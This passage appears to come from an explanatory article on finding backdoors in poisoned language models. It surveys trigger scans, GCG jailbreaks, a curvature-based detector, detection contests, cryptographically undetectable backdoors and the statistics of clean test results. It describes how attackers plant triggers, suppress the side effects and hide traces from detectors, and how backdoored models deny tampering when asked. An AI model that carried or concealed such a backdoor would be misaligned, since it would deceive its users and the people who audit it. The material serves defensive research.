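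The triggers also worked on material that was new to the models. In a post about the study, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a trigger learned on harmful requests from one dataset worked on requests from three others. A word that made a model label computer code as safe also made it label other kinds of text as safe. A tester therefore doesn't have to guess which requests the poisoner used, as long as the test requests would reveal the payload.

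### Scanning the vocabulary

The simplest search was a token look-up. Hughes and colleagues drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to them. They then inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate, which takes about 3.6 million runs for one model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was in the top three in 17. The post describes a smaller version, with a few hundred models and 12,000 random tokens, which ran into the same difficulties.

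A real tester would probably find fewer backdoors, because the researchers put the trigger on the candidate list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been in training. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger only about 19% of the time. A tester could try the whole vocabulary, but it doesn't contain a phrase such as "the year is 2027". Some of the misses, though, were backdoors that hardly worked, which no behavioural search could be expected to find.

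The bigger problem was that many other tokens also produced the payload. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, the planted trigger ranked first by making the model answer 97% of the harmful requests in the scan, but the other candidates had a median success rate of 53%. In a safety classifier built from Qwen3-4B, the trigger also ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random candidates changed the label to "safe". When the same model had a backdoor for answering harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th.

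Nobody planted these tokens, but they work as jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safety training should prevent. Poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general, and a tester who saw only the ranking could not tell a jailbreak from the trigger.

The Biden backdoor spread to other names, which is more useful to a tester. Its training data contained phrases such as "POTUS Joe" but never "Joe Biden", which the researchers kept for testing. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester would have found this backdoor by trying the name of almost any prominent American politician, but might then have misjudged which politician it was about.

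### Prompt optimisation and the curvature method

A tester who has the model's weights can also construct a trigger instead of picking one from a list. The usual method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a few arbitrary tokens to a harmful request. It uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to open with agreement, such as "Sure, here is". It tests a batch of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Hughes and colleagues optimised five tokens over up to 300 rounds.

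GCG never recovered a planted trigger, and neither did versions that also pushed the model's internal signals away from refusal. They found jailbreaks instead, because the method rewards any string that produces the payload, and there are far more jailbreaks than triggers.

Hughes and colleagues then looked for a difference between the two inside the model. They first measured how strongly the model is inclined to refuse an input $x$:

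$$
B(\theta, x) = h(\theta, x) \cdot d
$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal signal at one layer, $\theta$ is the weights, and $d$ is the direction in which that signal moves when the model refuses. They then calculated how the effect of the weights on $B$ changes when the input changes slightly:

$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
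$$

The number $\sigma_1$ is the largest effect that $M$ can have on an input change of a fixed size. The ratio of $\sigma_1$ when the prompt contains the candidate phrase $c$ to $\sigma_1$ when it doesn't is $\rho$. The researchers call this a curvature method because $M$ is a second derivative.

When a model refuses normally, its refusal depends heavily on certain weights, and $\sigma_1$ is large. The idea is that a jailbreak makes the model less likely to refuse but mostly preserves that dependence, while a planted trigger makes the model bypass those weights. If $\sigma_1$ is 10 for the plain request, a jailbreak might reduce it to 9 and a trigger to 2, giving ratios of 0.9 and 0.2. For the American politicians, the measured ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.22.

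According to the post, combining this score with the measure of refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG. The comparison favors the curvature method because it chose from a list of candidates, while GCG had to build a string from scratch. The preprint doesn't repeat the 42% figure, but reports that keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. Elsewhere it gives the ratio cut-off as 0.70. If the researchers chose 0.80 after seeing the results, it would probably separate triggers from jailbreaks less cleanly on new models.

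### Side effects

Some poisoned models differed from clean ones even when no trigger was present. On three tests of general ability, their accuracy stayed close to that of a matched clean model. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, they scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. Backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests lowered the score, while those that made it adopt a negative tone or criticise Musk raised it.

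Hughes and colleagues suggest that a tester could treat an odd TruthfulQA score or unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks as a warning sign. Both are worth checking, but the changes in TruthfulQA scores were relative to a clean model with the same fine-tuning, and the tester in this study doesn't have such a model. A weak tendency to refuse can also have other causes, since people have deliberately removed refusals from thousands of open models.

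An attacker can also try to suppress the side effects. In a further experiment, the researchers tried this by penalising any drift from the base model on clean prompts during training. The negative-tone backdoors still activated on about 68% of triggered prompts and 3% of others, excluding the 8-billion-weight models, whose general abilities collapsed. Backdoors for harmful requests mostly failed, with success rates averaging 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. The researchers did not measure whether a detector would miss the backdoors.

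By the post's own account, these backdoors were crude, made by cheap fine-tuning, and an ordinary audit would expose many of them. A search that misses them will probably miss better ones, and even a search that finds them may fail against a more careful attacker.

### Public contests

An earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, scored producing the payload separately from finding the trigger. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores. The first measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when the model was given the contestant's phrase. The second, recall, measured how closely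 the submitted phrases resembled the planted ones, based on shared word sequences.

The winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the target text and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences of roughly the right kind would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because short phrases share some words by chance. The best entrants could make the model print almost any target, but their phrases resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did.

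Part of the reason is that other strings produced the targets better than the planted triggers did. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search at a real trigger, it moved to a nearby string that worked better. A search that scores strings only on whether they produce the payload won't necessarily stop at the phrase in the training data. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that this gap grows with the size of the model.

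These results limit the earlier advice that any phrase that works like the trigger is enough to expose a backdoor. That advice holds for a phrase that a tester guessed or that the model leaked. A string that an optimiser built to force a particular output is much weaker evidence, because optimisers can force outputs from clean models too. The tester needs to try the string on a reference model, or run the same optimisation there and compare how hard it was to force the output.

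Methods that don't start from a known payload also struggle with false candidates. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search through sequences to which the model assigns high probability. Some harmless sequences scored higher than weak triggers, so a threshold low enough to catch those triggers also produced false alarms. In the October 2024 round of the US government's TrojAI programme, which used instruction-tuned language models, the detectors had an AUC below 0.6 (guessing would give 0.5), according to the programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

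Jane Street's 2026 contest was closer to a real search because entrants knew neither the triggers nor the payloads of its three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant called tushard, relays the organiser's results. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two. About 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Jane Street acknowledged that this backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to any mention of "pi", which must have made it easier to find.

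The trigger for the first large model was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid of squares. A tester who varied ordinary phrases would be very unlikely to produce one. White-box methods may have helped more. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, an entrant's account, reports partial success with them after prompting failed.

Some entrants thought they had found triggers when they had not. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* reports that the first model wrote a program that stored passwords unprotected when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." The effect vanished when the same words came from the user or the colon was missing. It appeared for 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030, but not for 2026. The official trigger was the Game of Life position, though these results look like careful evidence for a date trigger. The model may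 have been about equally likely to write the program either way, so that small changes to the prompt tipped the result. Running the same prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3 would help show whether the backdoor training contributed to the effect.

Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three models, but the organiser's count contradicts this. A contest organiser can correct such a claim, but a tester working outside a contest can rely only on repeated trials, harmless control phrases and a reference model.

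### Asking the model about its own backdoor

A tester might ask a model whether someone has tampered with it. Hughes and colleagues cite *AuditBench*, a 2026 study by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, as evidence that some altered models will reveal the tampering when questioned in the right way. Such an answer gives the tester something to investigate, but a leading question may also get a clean model to report a hidden behaviour it doesn't have. The tester should put the same questions to a reference model, then test any trigger that appears in the suspect model's answers.

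Getting a model to name its trigger seems to be much harder than getting it to report that it was changed. A method called diff interpretation tuning trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its training changed it. Khilar reports that the method recovered none of 100 triggers. A model can react to a phrase without being able to state the rule it follows, because its training examples taught it only the reaction. Microsoft's scanner avoids this difficulty by searching leaked training text instead of asking the model to describe its own behavior.

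If a model answers "no" when asked whether it has a backdoor, that is very little evidence that it doesn't. A backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger, and the normal answer is "no". A hostile publisher could also train the model to give that answer.

### Does a tester have to know the payload?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Their first reason is that ordinary models already contain countless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would therefore produce endless false alarms. Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

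Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built Microsoft's scanner, take the opposite position and assume no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour.

The "Respond Spanish:" argument depends on the tester having no reference model. A tester who has the base model can dismiss the phrase, because the base model also answers in Spanish. Without a reference model, the phrase's meaning still explains its effect, whereas nothing about the word "pls" explains why a model would start answering harmful requests. Meaning doesn't settle every case, because many jailbreaks are as meaningless as "pls".

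There may also be an internal difference. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pretraining that switches its output from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal ran at right angles to the direction that normally marks French, and simple classifiers of the internal signals still labeled the text as English until late in the network. A planted trigger can therefore produce French output by a different route from ordinary French text. But this is one harmless trigger in one model, and the comparison was with French text, not with an instruction such as "Respond French:".

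A backdoor can leave a detectable trace even when nobody has triggered it. Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's method have both recovered triggers from such traces, and Khilar's method used no information about the payload. An attacker may still be able to train a model to hide its trace from Khilar's method. But in the eight models that Khilar trained this way, the trigger still ranked first among the candidates at some individual place in the network, so a tester who examined a longer list of candidates would have found it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms the longer list would bring.

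Microsoft's claim also needs qualifying, because its scanner's final tests detect only fixed payloads and insecure code. A model that quietly recommended one company's products could pass both tests even if its trigger were among the candidate triggers being tested. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through the prompt or change position.

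A tester with the weights or a reference model can therefore look for candidate triggers without knowing the payload. Deciding whether a candidate is harmful requires some idea of what the harm would look like, though a list of possibilities is enough. With only chat access, the tester can't find a candidate without recognising its effect in the model's answers. Knowing the exact payload doesn't guarantee success either. Contestants in the 2023 challenge had every target text word for word and still failed to find the triggers.

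### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable in principle, meaning that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described two ways to build such a backdoor, both using a secret key that only the attacker holds. A test is efficient if its running time grows only moderately as the key gets longer.

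Their first construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The attacker adds this check to the model, so the payload appears only if the input carries a valid signature. To find a trigger by sending prompts, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Varying a suspicious phrase would not help, because a signature with one wrong character is as invalid as random text. This guarantee covers only black-box tests, and someone who reads the weights might notice the added check.

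The second construction resists detection by a tester who has all the weights. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers and stays fixed while the rest is trained. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains that the attacker follows the training procedure but hides a pattern in the random numbers. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

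Later work has extended these results. Khilar cites proofs for pretrained image models, and another showing that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor in a certain class of deep networks. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

In all of these constructions, the attacker sets the weights or controls the randomness of training. A hostile publisher can do that, but someone who plants web pages, contributes fine-tuning examples or rates answers can't, because the developer runs the training that sets the weights.

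### What poisoned data can teach, a defender can learn

Kaneko argues that a backdoor planted only through poisoned data can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. In his setting, a secret rule $V$ decides which inputs are triggers, with $V(x) = 1$ for a trigger and 0 for anything else. The attacker labels a set of inputs $S$ according to the rule, and the training procedure turns them into a model. If $B$ is 1 when the payload appears and 0 when it doesn't, then

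$$
h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)
$$

is a classifier for triggers, because seeing whether the model produces the payload reveals whether $x$ is one. Its error is no greater than the larger of the backdoor's two error rates, on triggers and on other inputs. The poisoning procedure is therefore also a way to learn the secret rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and obtain an equally good classifier. And if a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, poisoned data can't install it.

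Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by its own secret number and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the total left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained a model to produce the payload on triggers, and the defender trained another to recognise them. The table shows the range across the four models with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing would give 50%.

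| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers. The defender also did about as well as the attacker on three published attacks that use sentence structure, style or word statistics as triggers.

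The argument assumes that the defender has a large supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which a tester usually lacks. Kaneko acknowledges this and treats obtaining them as a separate problem. An operator whose logs contain many triggered requests may have enough, but a tester who has never seen the payload has none.

In one experiment, Kaneko tried to fill this gap by using PICCOLO, the search method described earlier, to propose likely triggers for a known payload, then taking the labels from the backdoored model's reactions. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings. When three to eight strings all had to be present, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

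A rule can also be easy to learn from examples but impossible to guess. A fixed phrase of ten random tokens is a very simple rule, and a few dozen examples would reveal it, but there are far too many such phrases to try. Kaneko's result removes one worry about poisoned data, that cryptography might hide the rule from everyone, but it doesn't show that a search without examples will find the trigger.

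### What no hits in 3,000 prompts means

If a search produces no payload, the tester can still calculate how common the payload might be. Let $q$ be the probability that a prompt of the kind tested produces it. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-q)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$
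(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

If a test of n prompts produces no hits, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the hit rate, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 prompts, that limit is about 0.1%. The approximation is good for more than about 30 prompts.

Even for prompts of that kind, the limit may not be very reassuring, because a service that answers a million of them a day could still produce up to 1,000 payloads a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million prompts. The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every payload. If the checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

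The limit applies to the whole mixture of prompts, not to each part. Suppose a tester divides the 3,000 prompts among 500 candidate phrases, six for each. The payload rate over the mixture is below 0.1%, but for any single phrase it could be as high as 39%.

For a backdoor, the overall rate depends on two quantities:

$$
q = f \cdot a
$$

Here $f$ is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and $a$ is the attack success rate. Assuming the payload's false trigger rate is zero, the test shows only that the product $fa$ is below 0.1%. If none of the prompts contains "Quartz ledger:", then $f$ is zero, and the product is zero whether the backdoor works every time or doesn't exist. Testing more prompts of the same kind, even three million, would not change this.

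The same limit applies to trials of a search method. Diff interpretation tuning had no successes in 100 attempts, so its success rate is probably below 3% for triggers like those tested. It could be higher for simpler triggers.

How far a clean result should reassure a tester also depends on how suspicious the model was beforehand. If $p$ is the probability of a backdoor before the search, $d$ is the share of backdoors that the search detects, and clean models always pass, then

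$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}
$$

If a model has a 10% prior chance of having a backdoor, a clean result from a search that detects half of all backdoors lowers that chance to about 5%. A clean result from a search that detects 88%, the rate of Microsoft's scanner on its fixed-payload models, lowers it to about 1%. But the detection rate $d$ must apply to the kinds of backdoors that the specific model being tested might contain. If the trigger is a Game of Life position and the search tries only phrases, $d$ is close to zero and the chance stays at about 10%.
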